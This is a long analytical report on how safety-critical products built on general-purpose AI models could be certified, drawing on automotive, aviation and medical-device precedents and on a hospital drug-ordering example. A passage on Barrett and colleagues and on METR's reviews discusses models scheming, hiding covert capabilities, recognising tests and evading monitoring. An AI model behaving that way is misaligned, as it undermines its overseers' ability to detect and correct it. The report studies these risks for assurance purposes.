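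Suppose a supplier sells a software module that carries messages between a car's computers and detects corrupted ones. The supplier doesn't know about the steering lock, so it assumes that some application will need to know when a message is damaged, repeated or missing. It derives safety requirements from that assumption, for example that the module must flag any message with a wrong checksum or sequence number. It also chooses an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, a grade from A to D that sets how rigorous the development must be, with D for the most dangerous failures. It builds the module, tests it against the assumed requirements and writes a safety case for it. It lists its assumptions in a safety manual, including that the application will check the flag before using the message.

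The car maker must compare the supplier's assumed requirements with the ones it derived from the hazards of its own car, and confirm that every assumption in the manual holds. If the steering lock's software ignored the flag, the lock could engage at speed even if the module worked perfectly. ZVEI says that if something doesn't match, the car maker must add another safety measure or find another part. It also warns that customers easily overlook how much work these checks take.

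Companies do sell parts on these terms. Microchip, for instance, publishes a safety manual for a range of chips and requires integrators to fulfil all the assumptions of use in it. But *Safety Element out of Context* (2012) describes difficulties in applying the procedure when car makers, their direct suppliers and chip makers each do part of the work.

### Reusable software in aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, introduced a similar arrangement in December 2004 in its guidance *Reusable Software Components*. The guidance covers software that many aircraft systems could share, such as operating systems, libraries and communication protocols. Companies don't have to follow it, but the FAA still lists it as active.

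Unlike a car supplier, the developer of an aviation component can't get it accepted before it has a use. The FAA writes an acceptance letter only after it has approved a first product that contains the component. The component is therefore first assessed as part of that product, and the letter lets later projects reuse some of the results.

How much of a component developer's evidence an integrator can reuse depends on a table that the developer draws up. DO-178, the standard for airborne software, sets a long list of objectives, and the developer asks for full, partial or no credit for each one. Full credit means that the developer's evidence meets the objective by itself, as long as its assumptions hold. With partial credit, the developer has to state what the integrator must still do. If the developer assumed a particular compiler (the program that turns source code into code a computer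 can run) and the integrator uses a different one, the integrator loses the credit that depended on that assumption.

When the component goes into a new aircraft, the evidence about its own requirements, code and development can carry over without another FAA review only if the component is unchanged, stays within the limits in the letter and raises no new safety concern. The integrator still has to test the component with the rest of the software and on the new hardware, measure its timing and memory use, and carry out any flight tests. The integrator must also examine the component's known faults and service record. The letter stresses that accepting the component in one project does not approve it for use in another.

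The letter covers a single version. If anyone changes the component, the new version must go through acceptance again as part of a project. An integrator that makes the change without the developer's help also becomes responsible for meeting all the relevant objectives. A firm that fine-tuned a language model would presumably be in much the same position.

The FAA's way of handling trade secrets could be useful for AI. A component's developer can place its source code and design documents in escrow, where the FAA can inspect them but the integrator normally can't. An AI developer could do the same with its training records, if an authority had staff who could understand them.

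It is less clear that the arrangement saves money. Aviation Today's *Reusable Software Components* (2005) reported that, under the old approach, getting approval to reuse software at a different FAA office could take more than half the effort of the first certification, so there was plenty to save. But BAE Systems looked at components of a helicopter's flight controls and found that the new route would cost more for that application. Its director of software engineering said he would be happier to go first if he had four or five similar applications. Honeywell's certification manager added that the first applicant does extra work that may help a competitor.

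These were early opinions, but companies seem to have been slow to use the guidance. Wood (2009) reported that the chart company Jeppesen thought its acceptance letter was only the second ever issued. This may be an undercount, since a voice-coding module had a letter by January 2005, and Aviation Week's *LynuxWorks has received an FAA* describes another for an operating system.

### Four layouts for an electric motor

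McDermid and colleagues have found it difficult to assess parts out of context, because the ways customers use a part can vary so much. For example, one of them advised on a flat "pancake" motor for electric vehicles. A car might have one motor at each wheel, or one on the rear axle and one for each front wheel. It might also have only rear-wheel drive, with either one motor on the axle or one for each rear wheel. They judge that covering all these layouts is more complex than analysing one actual design.

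The layout could change the effect of a failure, though McDermid and colleagues don't go through the failures. If a single motor drives both rear wheels and cuts out, the car loses power but keeps going roughly straight. If each rear wheel has its own motor and one cuts out, the other keeps pushing and the car pulls to one side. Switching off a faulty motor may therefore be sensible in the first car and hazardous in the second. An engineer who considers four kinds of failure, such as too little force or force in the wrong direction, has four cases to analyse for one layout and 16 for all four layouts.

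A language model has far more uses than a motor has layouts. Khlaaf's lists of application areas and human roles, which were meant as a start, gave 153 combinations. Checking each combination for only four kinds of failure would make 612 cases. Nobody could assess a model for every use in this way.

The number of possible uses is a smaller obstacle to assessing a model in advance than it looks, because ISO 26262 lets the supplier choose which uses to assume. A customer with a different use has to do more work or buy something else. The developer of a language model could assume one fairly narrow job, such as turning short typed orders into the fields of a form, and make no promises about anything else.

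A more serious problem is that a general-purpose model is finished before anyone assumes a use for it, so its developer can only measure what it has already made. The car supplier writes down its assumed requirements first, then builds the part to meet them with the rigour its chosen level demands. As an example of such rigour in ordinary software, Aviation Today reports that an executive at LynuxWorks estimated one person could scrutinise about 20 lines of code a day. At that rate, the core of an operating system, with 100,000 to 200,000 lines, would take 5,000 to 10,000 working days. No one can scrutinise a model's weights this way at any speed. A package for a language model would contain test results, but very little of the development evidence that certifiers rely on when failures must be extremely rare.

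The model's unneeded abilities are also a problem. ZVEI notes that an out-of-context part often has functions that a particular customer doesn't need, and that ISO 26262 allows these if the customer can make sure they stay off. With ordinary software, the customer can check that its application calls only the functions it should, or have the compiler strip out the others. A language model that reads infusion orders can also write poetry and suggest diagnoses, and the customer can't strip out any of these abilities because they all share the same weights. The customer can limit the model's output to a drug, a number and a unit, which will keep other text from reaching the pump, but a wrong number will still get through.

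### An illustrative package for a language model

According to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), developers of the most capable models don't currently give customers safety cases for the model as a component. The table below uses invented entries to illustrate what a developer could provide for one assumed use, turning typed text into structured data. The last column shows what the firm behind the hospital ordering tool could check without seeing inside the model.

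| Item | Invented entry | What the integrator could check |
|---|---|---|
| Languages and inputs | English and French text, up to 2,000 words, no handwriting | How well the model handles its own orders |
| Failure types and rates | Wrong unit in 50 of every million orders that abbreviate the unit | Common failures cheaply, rare ones at great cost, and never that the list is complete |
| Response time | 99.9 per cent of replies within four seconds | Every reply so far, but no future ones |
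| Version | Same weights, software and settings until December 2031 | Large changes only |
| Forbidden uses | Orders that don't give the patient's weight | That its own product obeys the rule |

The entry on inputs is the easiest to use. The integrator can test a sample of its own orders, including French ones that contain English brand names, and its software can reject any input outside the stated limits.

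The failure rates would be the most useful entry and the hardest to check. If the developer reported one error in 1,000 orders, the integrator could run 3,000 of its own and expect about three errors. Fifteen would be a clear sign that its orders were harder than the developer's. But to confirm a reported rate of one in a million, the integrator would have to run about three million orders without an error, which would mean repeating the whole assessment. It can therefore check high failure rates but has to trust the developer on the low ones, which certification mostly depends on.

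Rates are more useful if the developer breaks them down by kind of input, because the integrator can then apply its own mix. Suppose the model gets the unit wrong in one of every million orders that write the unit out in full, 50 of every million that abbreviate it, and 1,000 of every million that leave it out. In the hospitals that will use the tool, 90 per cent of orders are of the first kind, 9.9 per cent of the second and 0.1 per cent of the third. The expected number of errors per million orders is

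0.9 × 1 + 0.099 × 50 + 0.001 × 1,000 = 6.85.

That is almost seven times the tool's limit of one dangerous error per million. By the same calculation, abbreviations cause nearly three-quarters of the errors. If the form made doctors pick the unit from a list, every order would be of the first kind and the rate would fall to one per million, which leaves no room for any other sort of mistake. The firm could work this out before a pharmacist had checked a single order. It would then have to test whether doctors' real orders fail as rarely as the developer's examples, because the calculation assumes they do.

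Response times are easy to measure, but under the promise in the table, a hospital group that sends 2,000 orders a day would still get about two late replies daily. The developer's servers may also slow down when other customers are using them heavily, so good response times last month don't guarantee good ones in the future. The integrator can at least set its software to stop waiting after four seconds and return the order to the doctor.

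Repeating a fixed set of orders would reveal only large changes to the model. An auditor with access to the developer's systems could give much better evidence that the version has stayed the same. If the developer has published the weights, the integrator can run its own copy and compare the file's checksum with the one in the package. Nobody can test a promise about 2031, so it has to go into a contract.

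Forbidden uses are supposed to reveal assumptions that a customer would otherwise miss. Aviation Today describes a graphics library that draws the horizon on a pilot's display, written for aircraft that never bank by more than 90 degrees. Anyone using it in an aircraft that banks further would need to know about that limit. The library's programmers could find the limit in their own design, but a language model may have a similar one from its training data that nobody knows about, such as a tendency to answer as if all patients were adults. A cautious developer might forbid every medical use, which would be easy to write but would not help the hospital.

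### A safety case that didn't transfer

Barrett and colleagues tried using a real safety case as a component in someone else's product. They invented a robotics company that wanted a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write software for robots that work beside people. Four team members played the company's experts and decision-makers over 12 weeks. They started from Google DeepMind's argument that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming.

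The argument was of limited use to the robotics company. It covered use inside Google, where Google's oversight would help catch a scheming model, but customers get the model without that oversight. It also concerned severe harm, which outside reviewers had interpreted as losses of more than $1 billion, whereas the company wanted to keep losses from faulty code below $10 million. Some known objections to the argument were also unanswered. The team ended up designing its own controls, which it found difficult.

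This role-play covered a single hazard, but the problem with oversight is general, because a developer's package can't rely on monitoring that the customer won't have. Barrett and colleagues think an inability argument that makes no assumptions about oversight would be a very useful component, but they expect such arguments to stop working for the most capable models. They recommend that developers instead supply conditions of use, known failure modes with an analysis of reliability, and capability results tied to an identified configuration.

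### What the AI Act makes developers hand over

The EU's AI Act already requires part of such a package. The developer of a general-purpose model must give integrators documentation from which they can get a good understanding of its capabilities and limitations. The minimum contents include:

- the tasks the developer intends the model for, and the kinds of system it can go into
- the acceptable-use policy and the licence
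- the model's architecture and number of parameters
- the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- the instructions and tools that an integrator needs
- the type and origin of the training data, and how the developer selected it.

Developers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk.

This list covers the inputs and forbidden uses in the illustrative package fairly well. It doesn't require measured failure rates, response times or a promise to keep a version available. An integrator could argue that understanding a model's limitations requires knowing how often it gets units wrong, but the Act doesn't require that figure. The description of the training data could also be quite general, and it wouldn't show whether the data suited infusion orders.

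Another duty in the Act could be more helpful. The provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a component in it must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The duty seems to cover general-purpose models, even free ones. Once the duties on high-risk systems apply, the firm behind the ordering tool could use this duty to ask for failure rates by kind of input, though a large developer might not give them to a small customer.

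### Joining the general argument to the particular one

If a developer wrote such a package, the integrator would need a place for it in its own safety case. Habli and colleagues' BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) Argument provides a structure for this. Like McDermid and colleagues' outline, it has a general-purpose module that can support a purpose-specific one, which supports a system module. At the top, an ethics module weighs the benefits and risks for everyone affected. *What's Your Context* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2025) builds on this structure for integrators who use closed-source models.

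Each module should supply a claim that the module above it can use. For the ordering tool, the system module depends on the model making no more than one dangerous error per million orders, and the purpose-specific module contains the argument that the model meets this limit on these hospitals' orders. The general-purpose module has a different kind of claim, that the model's capabilities do not cause unacceptable outcomes. Its argument covers each capability in turn and is meant to show that the model can't cause such an outcome or that something would prevent it.

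That claim is useful, but it doesn't address confusion between micrograms and milligrams. In ISO 26262 terms, the supplier's assumed requirements hardly overlap with the customer's actual ones. The link between the two modules would be much stronger if the general module also included measured rates for ordinary failures, as in the illustrative package.

Information also has to flow from the system module down to the model. Habli and colleagues describe a model that learned to recommend treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Safety analysis had identified sudden large changes in the dose of a blood-pressure drug as a hazard. The model recommended such changes in 35 per cent of cases, compared with 3 per cent for clinicians treating the same patients. The researchers changed the model's inputs and retrained it with a penalty for large dose changes, which reduced the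 figure to 8 per cent. An integrator that found a similar hazard in a bought model could fine-tune it or report the problem, but couldn't change the original training.

Some evidence can come only from the place where a model is used. Habli and colleagues cite a study of infusions in intensive care, where the standard procedure requires a written prescription before a nurse gives a drug. In an emergency, a doctor may tell the nurse to start the drug, and the doctor then writes the prescription later. An ordering tool that refused to run the pump without a typed order could delay treatment for a dying patient. The model's developer could test the model thoroughly and still have no reason to discover this.

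### From general failure types to hazards

McDermid and colleagues, also at York, propose a way for engineers building specific products to use findings about general-purpose models. Safety engineers often look for hazards using HAZOP (hazard and operability study), in which they go through a design with prompts such as "omission", "commission", "too much" and "other than", asking at each point how that deviation could arise and what it would do. McDermid and colleagues suggest that researchers identify the classes of deviation typical of general-purpose models. The engineers on each product would then work out what each class means for their product.

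Distributional shift, for example, occurs when a system meets inputs unlike those it was trained on. To assess it for a self-driving car that crosses from France into Germany, assessors have to ask specific questions. Are the road signs different? Do signs that look the same have the same meaning? Are they the same size, so that the car can detect them from the same distance?

The developer might report that the model tends to fill in missing information when it should ask. In the ordering tool, this is a case of "commission", because the model supplies something that it shouldn't. If a doctor leaves out the weight of a 3.5-kilogram newborn and the model assumes a 70-kilogram adult, the order would set the pump to run at 20 times the right rate. The tool's dose-limit guard will block the order if it gets the weight from the patient's record, but it may let the order through if it gets the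 weight from the model. The developer's general report therefore leads to a specific requirement that the guard use the weight in the patient's record. In a tool for writing letters, the same tendency might only produce a wrong address.

The developer can't do this translation for its customers, because the dangerous direction of an error can differ between uses. In ZVEI's analysis of the steering lock, a false reading of zero speed is dangerous, while a false reading that the car is moving is safe because the lock stays open. With a pump, a rate that is either too high or too low can kill.

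McDermid and colleagues call their proposal speculative. To identify a deviation, engineers have to know what the system should have done, which is much less clear for a model with no particular use than for a pump with a set rate. Assuming a use, as car suppliers do, would reduce this difficulty because the developer could then specify the correct output. McDermid and colleagues also think the work would be intractable by hand, and suggest using tools that put simulated faults into models, or AI that searches for the deviation classes.

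### How much repeated work this could save

The saving depends mostly on how many integrators share the package and how much work each still has to do. Suppose each integrator would otherwise spend 2,000 hours on questions that don't depend on the use, such as common failure types, response times and security. (All the figures in this comparison are invented, apart from the pharmacists' hours worked out earlier.) The developer could spend 4,000 hours answering these questions once, in a reusable form, and each integrator would then spend 300 hours checking the assumptions. Each integrator would save 1,700 hours, so the package would save time overall with three or more integrators. With 100 integrators, the net saving would be 166,000 hours.

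| | Each integrator's own work | Total without a package | Total with a package | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 demanding uses | 25,000 hours | 2,700,000 hours | 2,534,000 hours | 6% |
| 100 undemanding uses | 1,000 hours | 300,000 hours | 134,000 hours | 55% |

The demanding case is based on the pharmacists' checking for the ordering tool, and the package hardly reduces that work. The package saves the largest share of work in uses where mistakes matter least and the law is least likely to require a certificate. Twenty firms all making ordering tools could save far more by sharing the pharmacists' results, but they would then be assessing the model for a known use.

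Replacing models frequently reduces the saving further. Under the FAA's rules, a changed component needs a new letter, and a new version of a model would similarly need a new package. A large developer could spend 4,000 hours on this every few months. The integrators' 300 hours would recur as well, though many of the checks could run automatically. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* recommends claims that state their context and their assumptions about the model's capabilities. An integrator could then see more quickly which claims a new version had undermined.

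A package from the developer would mainly help the firm design the ordering tool. The firm would know from the start to make doctors choose units from a list and to take the patient's weight from the hospital's records, but it would still have to test three million orders.

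## Certifying the developer or approving stages of development

A package written after training contains little evidence about how the developer built the model. To get that evidence, an assessor would have to start earlier, by examining the company or the training run. The US Food and Drug Administration tried examining companies in a pilot for makers of medical software. Examining the training run is mostly a proposal, though EU law now requires developers to assess some risks before they release a model.

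### The FDA's precertification pilot

Medical software companies may update a product many times a year, and the FDA thought that a legal framework dating from 1976 suited them badly. In July 2017 it launched the Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot to test whether it could examine a company thoroughly and then review its products more lightly. Nine organisations took part: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. The agency's final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), cites a paperwork law that requires an agency to get permission from the White House budget office before putting identical questions to ten or more organisations.

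Under the Pre-Cert plan described in FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?*, the FDA would appraise the company, decide whether a particular product needed review before sale, carry out a shortened review if it did, and monitor the product in use.

The appraisal covered 12 elements, including leadership, risk management, change control, testing and management of outsourced work. FDA staff interviewed engineers, clinical specialists and customer-service teams, and collected 250 metrics, such as complaints, defects and rollbacks (returns to an earlier version after a bad update). They learned more from these figures than from written procedures alone. The most mature companies could point to specific occasions when the figures had led them to improve a device.

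The FDA then tested whether an appraisal could replace part of a product review. It began with old submissions, replacing some of the software documents with a summary of an appraisal. The FDA concluded that reviewers needed either a brief statement that the company was precertified, which they would accept without further checks, or a detailed report. Anything in between raised more questions than it answered. This is a problem for general-purpose models, because most customers would probably get a short account of the developer's safety process, which falls between the two.

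The second test was supposed to use new products. Each would go through its ordinary review, and the FDA would compare the result with a mock submission based on the appraisal and the shortened review. But the FDA could use only the "De Novo" route, which is for new kinds of low- or moderate-risk devices, and few products qualified. A De Novo decision also sets requirements for later equivalent devices from any manufacturer, so the FDA couldn't confine the experiment to the nine participants. It also couldn't require extra information from them, and the information they volunteered was hard to compare.

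The FDA ended its software precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot in September 2022 after deciding that the approach was not practical under its existing powers. RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* quotes an expert who had warned of this early on and felt vindicated. In *The FAA Software Precertification Pilot Program* (the "FAA" in the title should be "FDA"), a post to a mailing list of safety engineers, Jones (2022) complained that the report contained no "key findings".

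The FDA found that appraising a developer could not replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. It also could not yet say for which low-risk devices an appraisal would be enough by itself.

### Good companies and safe products

FDA based the pilot on the premise that rigorous development processes result in safe and effective software, but did not test that premise. Even if it had completed the comparison with ordinary reviews, it would have learned only whether its staff reached the same decisions from different documents, not whether precertified companies' products injured fewer patients.

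Well-run companies probably do make safer products on average, but a regulator has to know how much safer. Suppose that 2 per cent of well-run companies' products have a serious flaw, compared with 10 per cent of other companies' products, and that a product review catches four flaws in five (all invented figures). With a review, the rates fall to 0.4 and 2 per cent. If the regulator stops reviewing the well-run companies' products, their rate returns to 2 per cent. That is no worse than the rate for other companies' reviewed products, but it is five times the rate with a review, and appraising a company does not show which of its products are flawed.

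The link between process and safety is weaker still for the developer of a general-purpose model. Good engineering processes mostly work by checking a product against its requirements, which a device maker gets from the device's use. A model developer could have excellent testing and version control without any requirement about micrograms. EASA's draft process rules for aviation avoid this by tying the evidence to a declared use. The developer wouldn't see the problem in its own figures either. If it handles a billion requests a day and a hospital group sends 2,000 of them, the model could get every hospital order wrong and raise the overall error rate by only 0.0002 percentage points.

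An appraisal could still show things that matter to every customer, such as whether the developer announces changes, how long it keeps old versions, and how quickly it traces a reported fault. Appraising the integrator might be even more useful, because the FDA's element on outsourced work would cover how the firm behind the hospital ordering tool manages its model supplier.

Aviation authorities approve organisations as well as products. In Europe, a company generally needs approval as a design organisation before it can obtain a certificate for a new type of airliner. In the United States, the FAA lets some manufacturers' employees make certification findings on its behalf. Boeing had this authority when it developed the 737 MAX, and congressional investigators later criticised the FAA's oversight of the company.

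### Permission to train, then permission to deploy

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes that the United States approve the most capable AI models in stages, much as the FAA approves types of aircraft. The scheme would cover any model whose planned training exceeded a high threshold of computing power.

The developer would first apply for a training authorisation, giving the regulator details of the model, a timetable, and forecasts of how its capabilities would grow. The regulator would verify the agreed safety and security measures. The process would start this early partly because someone could steal the model, or its own developer could misuse it, before its release.

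While the regulator monitored the training, the regulator and the developer would write a certification basis and a certification plan. The basis lists the regulator's requirements for deployment, and the plan describes experiments meant to show that the model meets each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments and the regulator would verify the results. If the model passed, the regulator would issue a deployment card stating the conditions under which the developer could deploy it, along with instructions for keeping it safe afterwards.

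The forecasts would also let the regulator check how well the developer understood its training run. Suppose the developer predicted that a half-trained copy would score 40 per cent on a test of virology skills, but it scored 65. Even if that copy were harmless, the regulator would have good reason to distrust the forecast for the finished model and could ask for stronger security before training continued.

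*Certified Safe* supports the aviation comparison by noting that American commercial aviation had only two deaths from 2010 until the paper's publication, with more than ten million flights a year. That figure counts only American flights, so it excludes the two crashes of the FAA-certified 737 MAX, which killed 346 people in Indonesia and Ethiopia. In January 2025, after the paper was published, a collision between an airliner and an army helicopter near Washington killed 67 people, though that accident has more to do with air traffic than with the approval of aircraft designs.

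### Requirements for a model with no fixed use

The FAA requires that everyone on board a larger airliner be able to get out within 90 seconds with half the exits blocked. A manufacturer can test this, and the FAA could write the requirement before seeing a new design because it knew an airliner would be full of people and might catch fire. A regulator writing requirements for a general-purpose model would know much less about what could go wrong.

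*Certified Safe* acknowledges five main challenges, including writing requirements that are specific, testable and comprehensive enough to guarantee that a model is ready to deploy. It urges policymakers to begin this work early.

Requirements about theft of a model's weights or its help with pathogens can be set without specifying how the model will be used. Designing reliable experiments to test these requirements would still be hard, but the purpose of the experiments would be clear.

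Ordinary errors are harder to deal with. Suppose the regulator required every model to get the unit wrong in no more than ten of every million clearly written drug orders. That limit would be ten times too loose for the ordering tool, which can tolerate only one dangerous error per million. If the regulator tightened the limit to one per million, a developer would need about three million test orders without an error to show that a new version complied, even if it sold the model only to programmers. The regulator could instead apply the limit only to models intended for drug orders, but it would then be certifying a use.

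A certification basis could also set requirements for the developer's conduct, such as keeping each approved version available for five years, announcing every change to the model's weights or settings, and publishing error rates for stated kinds of input. These requirements are specific however the model is used, and an inspector could check compliance. Keeping old versions available would also solve much of the problem with withdrawn models, which a certificate about pathogens would not.

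### The EU's checkpoints

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models has a safety chapter for developers whose models pose systemic risk, and it already contains something like checkpoints. Developers who sign the chapter agree to write down how they assess and reduce systemic risks. They must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They run quick evaluations at points chosen in advance, such as when training has used a certain amount of computing power, and do a fuller assessment before release. They then report the results to the European Commission's AI Office.

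However, nobody has to approve the training run or the release. The developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and decides whether the model meets them, though the AI Office can investigate and fine developers who break the law. Most leading Western developers signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Much of the Code concerns how the developer manages risk, so it is closer to Pre-Cert's appraisals than to an aircraft certificate. But its safety chapter covers only systemic risks, whereas the FDA looked at complaints and defects of every kind.

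### An outside review of a developer's case

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models and their risks, has reviewed several of Anthropic's arguments that its models are safe enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is 186 pages long, according to the blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. The report covers misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer did not intend), the automation of research, and chemical and biological weapons.

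The argument about misalignment looks much like a safety case. It has eight main claims, some with subclaims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and another is that harm from known misalignment is likely to be mitigated. Anthropic also lists ways the argument could be wrong, for example if models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment of this argument in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would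 detect a higher risk.

Jurkovic and colleagues based this fairly brief review only on the internal version of the report. Examples missing from the public version made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so someone who read only the public version could have been too reassured. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it, but it removed nothing. A certifier could normally demand evidence, and the company under review couldn't veto the certifier's decision.

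In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive private data about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. METR's accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but outsiders can't check much of the reasoning behind them.

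Anthropic's August report also describes changes to the company's threshold for automated research. The company may have had good reasons for them, but a developer that had agreed on a certification basis with a regulator would need the regulator's consent to change a threshold.

These reviews show that an outside group can find real weaknesses in a developer's argument before anyone has named a product. The October conclusion won't hold for long, though. If the risk is low mainly because the models can't do enough harm, the developer needs a new argument for a more capable model.

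### The UK's AI Airlock

The AI Airlock, run by the UK medicines regulator, starts with the product instead. It is a regulatory sandbox, in which companies and the regulator work out how to test a new kind of product before it goes through formal approval. According to GMJ News' *UK medicines regulator completes second phase of AI sandbox* (2026), the second phase ran from April 2025 to May 2026. It included the workshop where Numan and TORTUS discussed whether their software counted as a medical device. Products that take part must still go through the usual approval process afterwards.

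In effect, the regulator and the company can work on a certification basis for one product. Because they know who will use it and in which clinic, they can ask specific questions, such as what happens when a health coach explains a blood test badly. The developer of the underlying model would have no particular reason to study that.

The Airlock starts early in the life of the product, but the model inside it may already be fairly old. The second phase lasted 13 months, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was available for only about 14. An integrator that entered with a new model could have finished the phase just as the supplier was about to withdraw that model. The third phase may be more useful here, because it will concentrate on monitoring devices after sale and managing them safely throughout their lives, according to Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations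 published* (2026). In November the MHRA also announced a separate sandbox for digital mental health products in *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026).

### Cost, small firms and false confidence

Approving stages of development could be expensive, especially if hardware sat idle while the regulator decided. If a training cluster cost $2 million a day, a 30-day pause would cost $60 million. *Certified Safe* would avoid some of this cost by having the developer and the regulator write the requirements while training continued, but the experiments afterwards would still take time. If they took 60 days for each new model, Google would have had to wait that long to sell Gemini 4 Argon, which it then kept generally available for slightly more than 60 days. A regulator might reasonably let closely related models share some of the evidence.

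Large companies could absorb these costs more easily than small ones. A threshold based on computing power would exempt most small developers, and *Certified Safe* predicts that few models would be covered because they cost so much to train. But the threshold might also cover harmless models, and as training methods improve, a dangerous model might need too little computing power to reach it. Another way to protect small firms is to make duties depend on the developer's size, as the FRONTIER Act would. This US bill, introduced in July, would require risk-management frameworks and independent audits (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

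When companies are appraised on their record, new ones face a barrier as well as small ones, because a start-up with no products has no complaints or defects to analyse. FDA suggested that any new route could supplement the existing ones, so a start-up could presumably still submit its product for ordinary review, though it would be at a disadvantage against companies that qualified for a lighter review.

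A more serious objection is that certification could create false confidence. A hospital that saw "approved for deployment" might assume that someone had checked whether the model calculates drug doses correctly, when the regulator had looked only at weapons and theft. A certificate could also hide how weak the evidence was. In October METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion about misalignment but called the case for it inadequate. A simple pass would have recorded only the agreement.

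Supporters of approval can reply that customers already trust models because of advertising and rankings, so a certificate with a clear scope would be an improvement. The deployment card in *Certified Safe* could state prominently that nobody had assessed the model for medical use. This would help a careful integrator, but a hurried manager might read only the word "approved". It would be safer if the hospital's regulator refused to count the certificate as evidence about doses.

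### What can start before the use is known

The developer can produce some evidence early, and it has to record the training data when it trains the model. A searchable archive of that data would let the firm that makes the ordering tool check whether the data included its test orders.

| Evidence | Earliest practical time | Does it need a stated use? |
|---|---|---|
| Security, version control and handling of complaints | Before training | No |
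| Records of training data and design decisions | During training, and often impossible later | No |
| Tests for help with weapons or cyberattacks | During training, then again on the finished model | Only a description of who has access |
| Error rates on stated kinds of input | After training | An assumed one |
| Hazards, tolerable error rates and checked test orders | Before the model exists | Yes |
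| Performance of the finished tool with doctors using it | Once someone has built the tool | Yes |
| Rates of rare injuries | After many patients | Yes |

The integrator, here the firm behind the ordering tool, can start on the fifth row before a model is available, because hazards and correct pump settings depend on the hospital and its patients. It could spend a year having pharmacists check three million orders before it chose a supplier, keep the orders unpublished, and run them through a suitable model on the day it came out. The test would take about 17 hours, so the firm could spend most of the model's commercial life selling the tool instead of collecting orders. It would still have to find out how doctors behaved with the finished tool, which it couldn't do in advance.

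## Certifying the system around an uncertified model

The firm behind the hospital ordering tool needs three million test orders partly because it assumes the dose-limit guard and the confirming clinician together miss one dangerous error in 100. If they missed only one in 10,000, the model could make one dangerous error per 10,000 orders without more errors reaching patients, and 30,000 test orders would be enough.

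Engineers usually answer the claim that nobody can certify a system containing a general-purpose model by giving the model a job in which its failures do little harm, and placing the safety requirement on simpler parts that someone can assess. Regulators will sometimes accept this, as they did with UpDoc, insulin software in which a language model handles the conversation and a fixed algorithm sets the dose. But the approach suits some jobs much better than others, depending on what the simpler parts have to detect.

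### Guards, layers and narrow domains

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that engineers can't yet show that an AI component contains few faults, so they should design the system on the assumption that the component will fail. One of their examples is an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a certain block of airspace. AI software can choose the route. An ordinary navigation system tracks the aircraft's position, and an ordinary guidance system takes over if the aircraft crosses the boundary. Engineers can assess both systems in the traditional way, so the safety claim doesn't depend on the AI.

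Designers can sometimes change a product to make such a guard possible. A driverless shuttle bus on a public road has to recognise pedestrians, but on an isolated track it mostly has to determine its position.

The guard also needs something safe to do when it intervenes. The ordering tool can send an order back to the doctor, and a factory robot can usually stop. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its guard needs another way to fly it. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend an established design called Simplex for this. A learned controller normally operates the vehicle while a monitor watches it. If the vehicle is about to break a safety rule, a simpler, verified controller takes over. They want general-purpose models to assist within such a system without controlling it directly.

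A self-driving car on ordinary roads is harder to guard because the guard needs the positions of other road users, and software generally needs machine learning to find those from camera images. If the guard uses the car's own perception system and that system fails to detect a pedestrian, the guard will approve a path that hits them. Bloomfield and Rushby compare several ways of arranging the parts.

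| Arrangement | Can engineers assure it? |
|---|---|
| AI perception and AI control, with no guard | No |
| A guard on the car's actions that uses the same AI perception | No |
| The same guard with a second AI perception system of its own | No, if nothing compares the two systems |
| Two AI perception systems that build one shared picture for the car and its guard | Weakly |
| Any of these plus a simple backup without AI, such as radar with emergency braking | Yes, for the hazards the backup can detect |

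Combining several sources of perception can introduce new faults. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car in Arizona killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle. The car first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software kept changing its classification of her, from vehicle to "other" to bicycle, so it never correctly predicted her path.

The weakly assured layers are still useful because they reduce how often the backup has to act. Nuclear power stations have a control system that runs the plant, a limitation system that keeps it within a safe range, and a highly assured shutdown system. The safety claim depends on the shutdown system, but shutdowns are disruptive and expensive, so operators want the limitation system to handle most problems first. In a car, the main software might classify an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it, while a simple radar backup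 would brake hard. A middle layer that treated every unidentified object as an obstacle could change lanes before the backup had to brake.

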